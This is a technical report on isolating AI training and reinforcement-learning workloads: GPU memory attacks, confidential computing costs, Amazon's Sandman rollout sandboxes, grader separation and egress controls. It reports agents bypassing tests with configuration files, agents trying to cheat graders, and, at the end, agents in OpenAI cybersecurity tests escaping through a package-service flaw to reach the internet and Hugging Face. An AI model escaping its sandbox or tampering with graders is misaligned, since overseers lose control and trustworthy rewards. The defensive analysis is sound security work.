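Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), an Nvidia feature, partitions a GPU in hardware. Each partition has its own memory channels, so two tenants never have data in the same bank (a section of a memory chip). A partition works like a smaller GPU, and its tenant cannot use another partition's capacity when it is idle.

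An operator can also pass a whole GPU through to one virtual machine. The guest kernel then loads the Nvidia driver itself, and a hardware unit called the IOMMU restricts which parts of the server's main memory the card can reach. A flaw in the driver, or in the Container Toolkit inside the guest, should therefore let an attacker take over the guest but not the host. No other machine can use the card while it is assigned this way, which is expensive if the workload needs it for only a few seconds an hour.

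DeepSeek accepts weaker isolation for short GPU programs, which it runs in ready-made containers. It either runs several containers on one GPU to keep the GPU busy, or gives each container its own GPU for tasks where timing matters. Both modes still rely on the host's kernel and driver.

### Memory flips on shared cards

*GPUHammer* illustrates the difference between turn-taking and hardware partitions. Its eight bit flips on an Nvidia A6000 came from only four of the card's memory banks. The Toronto researchers tried four of the flips on five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. Two struck the highest bit of a weight's exponent, which usually makes the weight about 65,000 times larger. These flips cut the models' average accuracy from 71% to less than 0.1%, and the best model's from 80% to as little as 0.02%. The other two struck less important bits and had almost no effect. In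 models with 32-bit weights, none of the flips hit the highest exponent bit.

The attacks in these experiments targeted trained models that were answering queries. In a training job, a weight that suddenly grew 65,000-fold would probably make the loss jump, and the laboratory could return to an earlier checkpoint. A smaller change might be mistaken for noise.

Nvidia recommends defending against the attack with error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra check bits so that the card can repair any single flipped bit in a block. On the A6000, ECC takes up 6.5% of the memory, or about 3 of 48 gigabytes, and it slowed the tested machine-learning programs by 3 to 10%. Many systems with this type of card leave ECC off by default. MIG partitions and encrypted GPU computing also block the attack on another tenant's model, because they keep different tenants' data in separate memory banks.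 The researchers saw no flips on a data-centre A100 or an RTX 3080.

ECC seemed sufficient until 2026. Several groups found ways to produce more flips, and three of their attacks also gave the attacker control of the whole machine. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the same type of card with ECC off, compared with 16 for *GPUHammer* and 758 for the best attack in between. At that rate, two or three flips sometimes land in the same block. ECC can detect two flips but not repair them, and it can misclassify three as harmless and pass on the wrong data.

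With ECC on, the A6000 suffered an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each error made the card unusable until a reset or reboot, and recovery on a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes. A tenant could use these errors to stall a neighbour's training job. Lin and colleagues also gained root on the host with ECC on when one user had the card to themselves, so dedicating a GPU to a container doesn't protect the host from that container's user. A virtual machine with its own driver should contain the same attack, but the experiments ran on an ordinary host.

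The affected cards are workstation models, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The researchers found no flips on newer cards or on the GPUs they tested with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type on the A100 and H100, though this does not prove that HBM is immune. The result is therefore urgent for a university or small company that shares workstation cards, but much less so for a large training cluster. Newer data-centre GPUs also limit an uncorrectable error to the program that caused it, which weakens the attack on availability.

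The researchers informed Nvidia on 29 April 2026, and the company planned a security notice for 25 August. The researchers suggest stronger correction codes and memory that counts how often each row is accessed, but both need new hardware. In the meantime, administrators can watch for spikes in corrected errors, although the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. For the laboratory, the simplest response is to stop sharing these cards with people it doesn't trust.

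### Encrypted GPU computing

Confidential computing protects a workload from its host, whereas a microVM protects the host. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operator never holds, and detects attempts to change it. Recent Nvidia GPUs extend this protection to the card and the links between cards. Before sending any data, the customer can request a signed report from the hardware of the software it loaded, a step called attestation.

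Memory encryption suits a laboratory that rents servers and worries that an intruder or dishonest employee at the provider could alter weights in memory. It does not protect against a malicious package or poisoned document inside the encrypted machine, which has the same access as the training program.

In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid measured how much confidential computing slows training on one server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and Intel processors. They ran each job with encryption on and off and changed nothing else. They report in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that encryption raised the time for one training step of a 41-billion-parameter model from 13.95 seconds to 15.8, a slowdown of 13%. A model of similar size that uses only some of its parts for each token slowed by 11%. When the 41-billion-parameter model used 8-bit arithmetic, encryption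 slowed it by 24%. The chips calculated as fast as before, and all the lost time came from encrypting the data that the GPUs exchange at every step.

The performance loss when answering queries was only 1 to 3% on a well-configured system, but 30 to 40% with poorly suited software settings. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which reported an earlier test on H100 cards, found a loss of less than 7% for most queries. Reinforcement learning benefits in particular from these low losses, because most of its GPUs generate rollouts. Reflection used between four and five GPUs for generation for each GPU used for training. At a ratio of four to one, a 3% loss on generation and a 13% loss on training would average about 5%.

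The authors work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if customers think the overhead is low, and they assumed that the security guarantee holds. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, a university study by Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), found far larger slowdowns for a different training method, in which each GPU holds a complete copy of the model, works on its own examples and then exchanges its corrections with the others. On four GPUs, encryption made each step 8.7 times longer on average, and 41.6 times longer for the language model GPT-2-XL. The software sent many small messages, and the GPUs had to encrypt and verify each one. Packing them into larger messages cut the slowdown for GPT-2-XL to about threefold.

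A 13% slowdown would add just under three days to the laboratory's three-week run, while a threefold slowdown would stretch it to nine weeks. The newer result is probably closer to what a laboratory would see on current hardware with software built for large models, but the gap shows how much the slowdown depends on settings. Checkpoints would not be a problem, since each B200 can send about 10 gigabytes a second to main memory over the encrypted path, and eight cards could move a 500-gigabyte checkpoint off the GPUs in roughly six seconds.

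The overhead of training across several servers is harder to estimate. GPUs in different machines normally exchange data directly over the network, but Asad and Grunseid report that Nvidia's encrypted mode blocks this. The data must instead pass through each server's main memory over the slower encrypted path. They did not measure the effect, so their 10 to 13% figure can't be used to estimate the overhead of a large pretraining run. A new hardware standard should eventually restore the direct route.

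### Matching workloads to boundaries

The rows on model-written code are based on how DeepSeek matches sandboxes to tasks, though the table recommends more isolation than DeepSeek uses for ordinary software tasks. The other rows follow from the costs and failures above. Each boundary depends on narrow credentials, restricted mounts and an up-to-date host.

| Workload | Whom or what the boundary must stop | Boundary | Main cost |
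|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted pretraining on the laboratory's own servers | A malicious package or model file | Strict container, with whole servers for each job | Almost none if the job fills the servers |
| Notebooks where researchers install packages | The same, more often | Container without root; gVisor or Kata if the server also holds valuable data | Slower file access |
| Jobs of several tenants on one server | Another tenant | A virtual machine each, with a whole GPU or a hardware partition | Idle GPU capacity |
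| Sensitive training on a provider's servers | An intruder or insider at the provider | Encrypted virtual machine and GPUs | 10 to 13% on one eight-GPU server; unknown across servers |
| Short programs written by a model | Code nobody has read | gVisor, started afresh for each program | About 0.1 seconds at the start; slower system calls |
| Larger software tasks carried out by a model | The same, with more time and tools | MicroVM; containers only on servers that hold nothing else of value | Up to four times as many servers |
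| GPU programs written by a model | Code that also reaches the graphics driver | Virtual machine with a whole GPU, away from training jobs | One card per sandbox |
| Security exercises and deliberately hostile code | A capable attacker | MicroVMs on a separate cluster with one controlled route to it | Separate hardware, accounts and monitoring |

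## How is code written by the model isolated during reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a laboratory runs model-written code that nobody has read and uses the results to update the model's weights. The sandbox therefore has to isolate the model's commands from the rest of the development environment, as it would for any untrusted program, and from the grader that scores them.

### One rollout, step by step

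Amazon's Sandman service creates sandboxes for reinforcement learning. Yan and colleagues, who built it, describe how the company trains coding models.

1. The model receives a task. It includes a description of a bug, a copy of the faulty program, a container image with the software that the program needs, and tests for judging the repair.
2. The trainer, the program that runs the training job, requests a sandbox started from that image.
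3. The model writes a command, and a worker program sends it into the sandbox. A small program there runs the command and returns the output, and the model writes its next command. The model and the worker both run outside the sandbox.
4. When the model stops, the trainer extracts a patch, which is a list of the changes the model made to the original files.
5. The trainer starts another sandbox from the same image, applies the patch there and runs the tests.
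6. The test result becomes the reward. Once every attempt at the task has a reward, the trainer uses them to update the weights. It also deletes both sandboxes.

The weights never enter either sandbox, so the reward is the only intended path from the model's code to the weights.

Some systems, such as *LEGO-RL* (2026), also run the agent program that drives the model inside the sandbox. In *LEGO-RL*, the program's requests to the model go out through a proxy that records them. Running the agent there lets engineers train with an existing coding agent unchanged, but the sandbox needs at least one outgoing connection. Amazon's worker connects to the sandbox from outside, so Amazon can block everything the sandbox tries to send.

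### How one verdict changes the weights

Amazon trains with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes the usual form, with groups of eight. The software calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage sets how strongly the update pushes the model towards that attempt or away from it. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes.

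Suppose the hypothetical laboratory's coding assistant attempts a task eight times. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails.

| Verdicts on the eight attempts | Advantage of each passing attempt | Advantage of each failing attempt |
|---|---|---|
| All fail | none | 0 |
| One wrong attempt passes | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Two correct attempts pass | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Two correct attempts and one wrong attempt pass | +1.29 | −0.77 |

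If all eight attempts are wrong and someone changes one verdict to a pass, a group that would have had no effect now trains the model to repeat a wrong answer. If two attempts are correct and a wrong one also passes, the wrong attempt's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29, and the advantage of each correct attempt falls by a quarter. Amazon usually combines four groups of eight in each training step, so one verdict can change the advantages of 8 of the 32 attempts.

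One false verdict among thousands does little harm, but a pattern of them can do much more, as *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains. Random errors weaken the reward signal. If a grader wrongly passes 10% of bad attempts and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, the signal falls to 80% of its full strength but still favors good attempts over bad ones. A model cannot learn to trigger random errors, but it can learn to trigger a consistent one if it finds the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

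Someone who can make the grader pass a certain kind of program has much the same power as someone who can add such programs to the training data. They don't need to write the programs themselves, because the model produces them during training.

Graders also make consistent errors without any tampering. Yan and colleagues found two tasks in a public set whose official tests passed an empty patch, which changes nothing. In Amazon's largest group of runs, roughly a fifth of the passes on those two tasks were wrong, or 0.31% to 0.37% of all rewards in that group. Amazon now checks each task before training, and the trainer drops it unless a known correct repair passes and an empty patch fails.

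### Why grading happens in a separate sandbox

During a rollout, the model's commands can change almost anything in the sandbox, including the tests, the program that runs them and the installed packages. If the trainer ran the tests there, the results would depend on files that the model could have edited. Amazon's trainer copies only the patch to a new sandbox and restores the official tests.

The patch can still carry something that affects the tests. An earlier Amazon agent had bypassed them with a test-configuration file, so the trainer now leaves such files out of the patch. Most of the runs that Yan and colleagues report took place before that change. They searched 211,625 of the rollouts for these files and found them in ten rewarded patches, but the files had not changed the verdict on any of the ten. The search left out most runs in the two largest groups, so it is good evidence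 that this method was rare but does not show that it never worked.

Grading in a separate sandbox still runs the model's code, because the tests have to run the program the model repaired. The grading sandbox therefore needs the same restrictions as the rollout sandbox. The advantage of a separate sandbox is that it contains nothing the model installed or left running during the rollout.

This approach is older than language models. According to *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), the automatic graders of programming competitions have long run untrusted code, and a survey of attacks on them recommends separating trusted grading components from submissions, with only a narrow interface between them. But a coding agent hands over a whole altered environment, not the single program a contestant submits. The paper presents a benchmark, SplitBench, that reduces this environment to a limited candidate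 before grading. Its designers claim the verdicts hold even if the agent knows how the grading works. Amazon's patch is a similar reduction, but Yan and colleagues point out that their checks before training use stored patches, so they do not test the step that extracts a patch from files the model has edited.

The benchmark *sudo L7* (2026) grades work in the container where the agent produced it. After the agent's turn ends, it copies in the grading criteria, stops any processes the agent left running, and compares the grader program's hash with that of the published release. It reads the grade from the grader's own output rather than from a results file, which the agent could have altered. This list of precautions is manageable for a test that runs a few hundred times. In training, the model has millions of attempts to find a precaution missing from the list, so grading in a container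 started from a clean image is safer because it needs fewer precautions. LEGO-RL takes a middle course by mounting the grading tools read-only. The LEGO-RL paper reports both agents taking shortcuts that exposed grading information and faults in the environment that made the reward independent of what the agent did.

Starting a new sandbox for every grading takes time, so Amazon tested reusing them. One method is to reset the program's files with its version-control tool after each grading. Yan and colleagues ran 787 gradings this way and got 64 wrong results, including all 60 gradings that followed contamination they had planted. A stricter method, which compares files, packages, settings and processes with a record made when the sandbox started, gave no wrong results. However, it does not check everything, and if a sandbox is faulty from the start, the record will be faulty too. In one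 case, a defective grading sandbox stayed in use and four wrong scores of zero followed. Amazon grades in fresh sandboxes by default and keeps reuse as an option.

### Sandman's scale and what it trusts

Between 3 and 17 October 2026, Sandman created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs, or about 26,000 per run. Up to 27 runs were active at once on 432 GPUs. Roughly 1.9 million of the sandboxes (60%) were for grading, partly because a single attempt could use two grading sandboxes.

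Yan and colleagues also report a peak of 11,858 sandboxes at once, reached in a later scaling test. Each of those sandboxes had a tenth of a processor core, 128 megabytes of memory and no network guards, while a normal coding sandbox gets two cores and 8 gigabytes. The peak therefore shows how many sandboxes the service can start, but not that Amazon has run that many guarded coding environments at once.

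Sandman runs on a Kubernetes cluster that Amazon's teams share. Yan and colleagues trust the trainer, the graders and the cluster's control system, but not code that the model writes or other teams' workloads. Sandman's account can create and delete sandboxes in its part of the cluster but cannot write network policies, the cluster's built-in firewall rules. The sandboxes hold no credential for the cluster's control interface.

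Sandman cannot write cluster-wide rules, so it sets network rules inside each sandbox. Two small set-up containers write these rules before the model's container starts. They have permission to administer the sandbox's network, but the model's container does not, so even code running as root inside it cannot change the rules.

| Boundary | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Container | An ordinary container without privileged mode; guarded sandboxes also cannot build raw network packets | The kernel is shared, and the model's code runs as root without a system-call filter, a user namespace or read-only system files |
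| Outgoing traffic | Rules block everything except replies and traffic inside the sandbox, and fail closed | Sandboxes without the outbound guard |
| Incoming traffic | Every call except a health check needs a token unique to that sandbox, and only the trainer's machines and the host server can connect | Past misuse, because Amazon kept no logs of requests |
| Cloud credentials | The outbound guard blocks the cloud's metadata service, which can give a program temporary credentials | Unguarded workloads can still reach that service |

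### What Amazon found when it tested the running system

Two live checks showed that the guards did not cover as much as their operators had assumed.

Amazon's engineers tried to reach guarded sandboxes from an unrelated workload. The sandboxes could not send traffic out, but the small program that runs the model's commands accepted connections from anywhere on the cluster network without authentication, so the unrelated workload could run commands inside them. Yan and colleagues note that such access to a grading sandbox could be used to change its files and therefore the reward. A rival team, a malicious package in another job or another model's code could have gained access the same way.

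The missing boundary was on incoming traffic. Amazon added the token and the inbound guard, and both worked when the engineers repeated the attempt. Yan and colleagues report no sign that anyone had exploited the gap, but they did not audit for it and could hardly have done so without request logs.

The other check found that six sandboxes that Amazon had started to test its grading tasks were labelled as having no internet access but could reach the internet. The label and the guard that blocks outside connections were separate pieces of software, and only a modified version of Sandman, used in some of the earlier training runs, installed the guard. Sandman now refuses to apply the label unless it also installs the guard's rules, and after this change attempts to connect to the internet failed. The damage was small, since all 2,540 sandboxes with the same label that were already on the cluster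 did have the guard.

The incorrect label is the more useful lesson for the laboratory because it is such a common mistake. Anyone who checked the configuration would have read that the six sandboxes were isolated. Before grading begins, Amazon now runs a small program inside the sandbox that tries to connect to the network and compares the result with the declared setting. The program also checks the memory limit, user account and several other conditions.

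None of the 3.1 million sandboxes had the inbound guard or the token, and about 293,000 of them, in the two smallest groups of runs, had no outbound guard. The figure is evidence that Sandman can supply sandboxes reliably at scale, but it provides little evidence of how well the current guards withstand an attack. Yan and colleagues report a training run of 20 steps and 640 gradings with the complete current version. It worked and left no sandbox behind, but they say it did not test security against a malicious tenant.

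Leftover sandboxes are also a risk, because model-written code may keep running in them after the job has lost track of them. If a trainer cancels a request after the cluster has accepted it, the sandbox can still start with nothing waiting to use it. In one stress test of an earlier version of Sandman, 5,904 sandboxes remained until the whole job ended. Sandman now remains responsible for each request until it has deleted the sandbox or handed it to another task. Kubernetes also removes any remaining sandboxes when the trainer shuts down.

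### What the guards cost

When Amazon created sandboxes one at a time, the median creation time was 2.2 seconds without network guards and 3.7 seconds with both. The 1.5-second difference is close to the 1.3 seconds that Kata's lightweight virtual machines added to a container's start in the earlier measurements, although the two tests ran on different systems. In a burst of 10,000 requests, Sandman took 315 seconds to deliver all the sandboxes with both guards and between 237 and 282 seconds without them.

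Most of this delay doesn't slow training, because the trainer updates the weights from finished attempts while others are still running, and a rollout sandbox spends between 74% and 91% of its time waiting for the model's next command. Yan and colleagues traced what each training step had been waiting for and found that rollout sandboxes that were still starting accounted for at most 0.9% of the time, and new grading sandboxes for 4.5 to 6.8%. The sandboxes' processors and memory cost an estimated 1.7 to 4% as much as the GPUs.

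In six pairs of training runs, Amazon compared its original grading with a package of changes that included the task check, reused grading sandboxes and access tokens. Models trained with the package solved a smaller share of the held-out tasks, by 2.33 percentage points (95% interval −4.22 to −0.43). Chance may explain part of the gap, since a stricter statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0625. The package also removed three training tasks, and it capped the number of reusable sandboxes so tightly that half of the gradings had to wait for a new one. The experiment therefore can't show which change mattered, but engineers who tighten security around a grader should compare the resulting models as well as the speed.

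### Why Amazon keeps a shared kernel

Yan and colleagues run model-written code in ordinary containers partly because microVMs need bare-metal servers or nested virtual machines, as mentioned earlier. They also decided against gVisor because it supports only part of the packet filter that the outbound guard depends on, and they have not measured its overhead. They therefore disclaim any protection against a malicious co-tenant.

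MicroVMs seem feasible but take effort to run reliably. For a comparison in the same paper, the team ran CubeSandbox, an open-source microVM system, on 42 Amazon cloud servers with nested virtualisation. It restored a small prepared sandbox in 0.08 seconds, but in a burst of 10,000 requests only 7,740 sandboxes worked on the first command. The team had switched off a readiness check that failed on its installation, and it says the set-up may not have been the best possible.

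Neither reason explains the other gaps in the table's container row. A system-call filter needs no second kernel, and agent-sandbox, a rival system in the comparison, ran with Docker-style default filtering and without root. It delivered all 10,000 sandboxes once the team had slowed its requests and added retries. Some coding tasks need root inside the sandbox to install packages, so Amazon could not remove it everywhere. The filter looks easier to add. DeepSeek also runs many of its sandboxes as containers. It gives each one its own AppArmor profile, a list of what a program may do that the Linux kernel enforces, and filters its network traffic in the kernel. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains that the company does this because it frequently sees agents try to cheat the grader or accidentally crash the environment during reinforcement learning.

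Code that escaped from one of Amazon's containers would take over a server that other people also use. One of the server types has memory for 21 sandboxes of the usual size, so an escape could expose some 20 others. If any of those were grading sandboxes, the escaped code could control their rewards. The sandboxes run on servers without GPUs, so the code would need at least one more step to reach the model's weights. The risk is easier to accept because Amazon's cluster serves its own teams and its model is more likely to find a badly written test than a new kernel flaw. The same choice would be much harder to defend for a laboratory that trains a model to find security flaws.

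### Rootless containers on a research cluster

Research clusters like those described earlier rarely let users run Docker. *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Nvidia that works without it. The trainer sends a task to a separate server program, which starts the sandbox, runs the model's commands and returns the finished attempt with its reward. The trainer and the sandboxes can therefore run on different machines.

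Each sandbox is a Singularity container. The model can appear to be root inside it, which lets the model install packages, but it has no root rights on the server. An option cuts the container off from the network. After the model's last command, the server program closes the container before scoring starts, so no process the model left running there can interfere with the score. For programming puzzles, the scorer takes one solution file and runs it against hidden tests.

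This design protects the cluster from the training job better than it protects the training job from its own model. Every container runs under the account of the researcher who started the job, so code that escaped from one would have that researcher's permissions, which may include writing to the checkpoints and the grader's files. Research clusters tend to have one file system that every machine can reach, so moving the rollouts to other machines does not by itself help. The laboratory could run rollouts under a separate account with no access to checkpoints, if the cluster's administrators will create one.

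ProRL Agent gives each container its own local address so that many can run on one server without clashes, but processes that share a server's network can normally connect to one another's local addresses. Zhang and colleagues switched the model's commands from the network to Unix sockets, which are connections through files, because these are faster. Sockets can also be safer, since file permissions control who may connect. But the permissions don't separate containers that belong to the same user, which is the kind of gap Amazon needed the token for.

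Zhang and colleagues measured training results and speed, not resistance to attack. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the system fixed 18.0% of the bugs in a standard test set, up from 9.6%, and throughput grew almost in proportion to the number of machines. A research group can evidently train coding agents without root access or a cloud provider. The system's isolation is probably enough for a cluster where all the users are known and the worst likely event is a runaway command.

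### A broker for an agent that launches training jobs

A model that repairs bugs can work in a sandbox with no access to the cluster, but some agents need that access. *ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Amazon that makes training jobs faster. In each search, called a campaign, the agent changes a setting, such as how to divide the model among GPUs, launches a short trial, reads the result and tries again. It stops when it judges that further trials would gain little or when its GPU budget runs out. *ATTUNE* does not cover reinforcement-learning rollouts, but it raises the same isolation problem in a harder form, because its agent is meant to start jobs that train models.

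Each campaign in the main experiments ran in a new sandbox that held the agent's instructions, a working folder, and the model's checkpoint, data and correctness rules. The agent could write only to the working folder. It could reach the cluster only through a broker, a program outside the sandbox that accepted jobs only for that campaign, checked each job's description and logged every request. An agent with an ordinary user's cluster credential could have read other campaigns' results or stopped their jobs. With the broker, the worst the agent could do on the cluster was waste its own budget or launch a bad job.

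Fan and colleagues audited 36 campaigns and report that the sandbox and broker refused every request for a file or cluster object outside the campaign. The audit also found that the training container images happened to include ten files with ready-made settings for the models in the test, and the sandbox did not stop the agent from reading them. No campaign opened these files. Reading them would have compromised the experiment but not the weights.

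The figure of 36 campaigns somewhat overstates the evidence. Half of them used random search or Bayesian optimisation (a statistical method), which pick settings from a fixed list and so wouldn't be expected to look for forbidden files. Language models ran the other 18, but nobody had told them to try to get out. The result is good evidence that the broker works in normal use, where an agent might get into other people's files by accident. It is still unknown how well the broker would hold up against an agent trying to break it.

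The broker decides which jobs may run, but a permitted job can still damage a model. A separate program, whose rules the agent cannot edit, rejects settings known to change what the model learns. It also compares the job's loss at the first training step with the original job's. In tests it passed all 460 legitimate runs and caught 34 deliberate or known faults. It missed all nine faults that affected only the weight update, because these barely change the first loss, if at all. Fan and colleagues reply that such faults come from changes to code, and their agent changes only settings. That defence holds as long as the sandbox also stops the agent from editing the training code.

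Four more campaigns tuned Nvidia's published benchmark jobs. They used a newer model with web access and ran without the sandbox or the broker. The correctness checks still applied, but the audit did not.

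## How can training be cut off from the internet and still get the packages and data it needs?

Before job A in the hypothetical laboratory can start training, its server needs the training framework, the packages it depends on and a version of the dataset, most of which originally came from public sites. If the job can connect to any address on the internet, it can download a malicious package, and passwords, data and weights can be sent out. An intruder with a program inside can also use the connection to send it commands. If the job can't connect to anything, it may not start.

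OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes the same conflict on a single laptop. By default, commands run by the company's coding agent have no network access. This stops them from uploading files they can read, but also from downloading packages a program needs.

Job A is fairly easy to cut off from the internet because it needs its packages only once, before it starts, and then exchanges data only with other machines in the laboratory for three weeks. Reinforcement learning is harder. A coding assistant may need to install a package in the middle of a rollout, and a model learning to search the web needs web pages to search.

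### Two malicious downloads

In May 2026 a Hugging Face repository posing as OpenAI's reached first place on the site's trending list and delivered an infostealer, a program that collects passwords and other credentials, according to CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026). Hugging Face removed it after the security company HiddenLayer reported it. The repository contained only a loader, a script that fetched the infostealer from another server when run, so scanning the repository's files would have missed the infostealer. CipherWatch, a little-known security blog, puts the number of affected users at 244,000. Such figures usually come from download counters, which include automated and repeated downloads, so far fewer people may have run the loader.

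An older case affected PyTorch, a framework for training models. Between 25 and 30 December 2022, people who installed its nightly test version on Linux could receive a malicious package from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site that supplies most Python packages. It had the same name as a package that PyTorch's developers kept on their own site, and the installer preferred the public copy. The malicious package collected files, including keys for signing in to other machines, and sent them out. The developers renamed their package and told users to remove the malicious one.

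Both programs needed the internet to get in and again to do their work. In the laboratory, if the job had been able to download the fake repository but not connect to unlisted servers, it would still have run the loader, but the loader would have failed to fetch anything. The firewall would also have logged the failed attempt.

### Four ways to supply a job

Under default-deny egress, a firewall rejects all outgoing connections except those to listed destinations. The protection depends on what is listed. Job A's list contains only the storage service, the scheduler and the job's other servers, all of which are inside the laboratory. A more relaxed laboratory might add PyPI and Hugging Face. Each is a single entry on the list, but anyone can publish there. A program that can reach Hugging Face to download a model can also upload one, unless a proxy between them allows only read requests.

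GitLab (2026), which sells software development tools, points out that many such lists were written when only build jobs used them. A build job runs the same few steps every time and uses only the entries those steps need, but an agent may try everything on the list, and models are getting better at combining small flaws. GitLab therefore recommends tightening the lists. This is sensible, although a list that is too tight means researchers have to ask the security team for access every day.

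An internal mirror is a server inside the laboratory that keeps copies of outside packages. Jobs connect to the mirror, and only the mirror connects to the internet. Many mirrors fetch any package the first time a job requests it, so jobs still control what the mirror downloads. A curated mirror holds only packages that someone has approved. A compromise is to hold back every new version for a week, which would have kept out the false PyTorch package because it was online for only five days. The delay also applies to urgent security fixes, so someone must be able to approve them early. The mirror must also give the laboratory's own packages priority over public ones with the same name. Otherwise, jobs could install a false public package, as happened with PyTorch.

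Pinning means recording the exact version of every package a job uses, including dependencies. If the record also includes each file's cryptographic hash, the installer rejects any file that differs from the recorded one, wherever it came from. Hash checking would have blocked the false PyTorch package for anyone who had recorded the real one's hash. It doesn't protect against a package that was already malicious when someone recorded its hash, and it doesn't check what a package downloads once it runs, so it would not have caught the fake repository's loader.

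Pinned packages also become outdated, and even a team that updates promptly can miss a fix. The developers of Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, corrected a programming error in its source code in February 2026, before anyone knew it was a security flaw, but did not release a new version at the time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anyone who installed official releases still had the flaw until OpenAI reported it months later.

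With a full offline copy, someone gathers the packages, data and any necessary web pages in advance and brings them into an environment that has no route to the internet. This takes little effort for job A, because a container image can hold every package. But nobody can foresee everything a researcher will want, so work stops whenever something is missing.

| Measure | Malicious package coming in | Passwords or data going out | Upkeep |
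|---|---|---|---|
| Default-deny egress with some public sites on the list | Can arrive from any listed site | Can leave only through listed sites | Handling requests for new destinations |
| Internal mirror as the only listed destination | Less likely if the mirror delays or approves packages | Can leave only through misuse of the mirror or a flaw in it | Updating the mirror, approving packages |
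| Pinned and hashed packages | Rejected if it differs from the recorded file | No protection | Recording each new version |
| Full offline copy | Only if it was already in the copy | No intended route | Refreshing the copy, storing it |

The laboratory can combine these methods so that researchers notice little. A build machine, which has no access to the datasets or checkpoints, fetches packages from the mirror, checks their hashes and makes a container image. The image goes through a gate, and job A starts from it with no connection to the mirror. Only notebooks need the mirror during the day. Rollout sandboxes can start from images that already contain each task's packages, as Amazon does for its coding tasks.

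New training data needs a similar arrangement because it has to be collected from the internet. One program with internet access can download documents into a quarantine folder, to which it has write-only access. Another program, with no internet access, reads the folder, cleans the documents and proposes a new dataset version to the gate. An attacker who takes over the downloading program can still supply bad documents but can't change an approved dataset. An attacker who uses a document to exploit a flaw in the cleaning program gains control of a program that can't connect to the internet.

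### How much can leave through a narrow opening

Some traffic, such as logs, measurements and results, nearly always has to leave the training environment. An egress cap limits the speed of outgoing traffic. Suppose a model's weights take up 1 terabyte. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a common speed for one server, an intruder could copy them in about 13 minutes, which leaves little time to respond. With a cap of 1 megabyte per second, the same copy would take 11.6 days.

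The cap has to apply to the cluster as a whole. If each of 10,000 servers may send 1 megabyte per second, together they can send out the terabyte of weights in 100 seconds. An intruder may also shrink the weights first. Storing each one in 4 bits instead of 16 makes the model slightly worse but a quarter of the size, which cuts the transfer time under a cluster-wide cap of 1 megabyte per second from 11.6 days to 2.9. The same cap slows legitimate transfers. The laboratory's own 500-gigabyte checkpoint would need almost six days to reach a production service in another building, so releases need a separate route that only the release gate can use.

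The main advantage of a cap on outgoing traffic is that it works even if nobody recognises the attack, because it applies whether the data looks like weights or ordinary logs. An engineer can check the cap by measuring the traffic on one cable. It gives the people who watch the cluster days instead of minutes to catch an attack.

A bandwidth cap does little against tampering, which needs very few bytes. A password is only a few bytes long, and the six-parameter edit that hid a backdoor in the digit reader described earlier would fit in a few dozen. The 250 poisoned documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues held about 420,000 tokens, or roughly 1.7 megabytes at four bytes per token, so an incoming connection with the same cap would admit them in two seconds. A laboratory that worries about altered weights therefore gains more from a short list of allowed destinations than from a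 slow connection.

### Why the mirror and the name server belong to the boundary

A mirror can reach the internet and every notebook can reach the mirror, so anyone who takes control of the mirror from a notebook has internet access, whatever the firewall's rules for notebooks. The mirror is therefore part of the security boundary, along with the firewall, although security plans often treat it as a convenience for researchers. It is also more complicated than the firewall, which compares addresses with a list. A mirror reads requests, unpacks files, manages accounts and keeps a database, and each of these functions can contain a flaw.

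The mirror also connects workloads that are supposed to be separate. If two sandboxes can both write to it, one can leave a file for the other, so a shared service needs to be read-only for the workloads that use it unless there is a good reason to allow writes. Each workload also needs its own credential for the mirror, as it does for the storage service.

A name server is easier to forget. It translates names, such as a website's, into the numerical addresses that computers use, and nearly every program depends on one. If it has no record of a name, it normally queries other name servers, including some on the internet. A name server that does this for any request from an isolated workload connects that workload to the internet indirectly. In an isolated zone, it should translate only the laboratory's own names and refuse all others. Changes to its settings need the same care as changes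 to the firewall's.

Services for metrics, logs and sign-ins belong on the same list, because each accepts data from inside the isolated zone and many send it on to a vendor's servers outside.

### OpenAI's package service, July 2026

OpenAI's research environment already used several of these measures, according to the company's technical report on the incident. Each run had its own isolated containers, which fetched packages from internal mirrors instead of public sites. OpenAI used the mirrors to allow necessary installations with less direct outside access, and also expected them to be more reliable. Some workloads could read web pages through a centrally controlled cache, and others were supposed to have no internet access or no tools.

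In July 2026, agents in cybersecurity tests used a previously unknown flaw in the package service to reach the internet, and from there broke into Hugging Face. The service ran Artifactory, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes as commonly used software for caching package repositories. The test environment was also used for training.

Warnings had been appearing for two months. On 8 May an agent in a training run received a task that needed files from the internet, which it could not reach. It tried to get out through the package service and failed. On 26 May agents got out that way, and an internal team noticed forbidden internet access around the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual scanning inside the research environment. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

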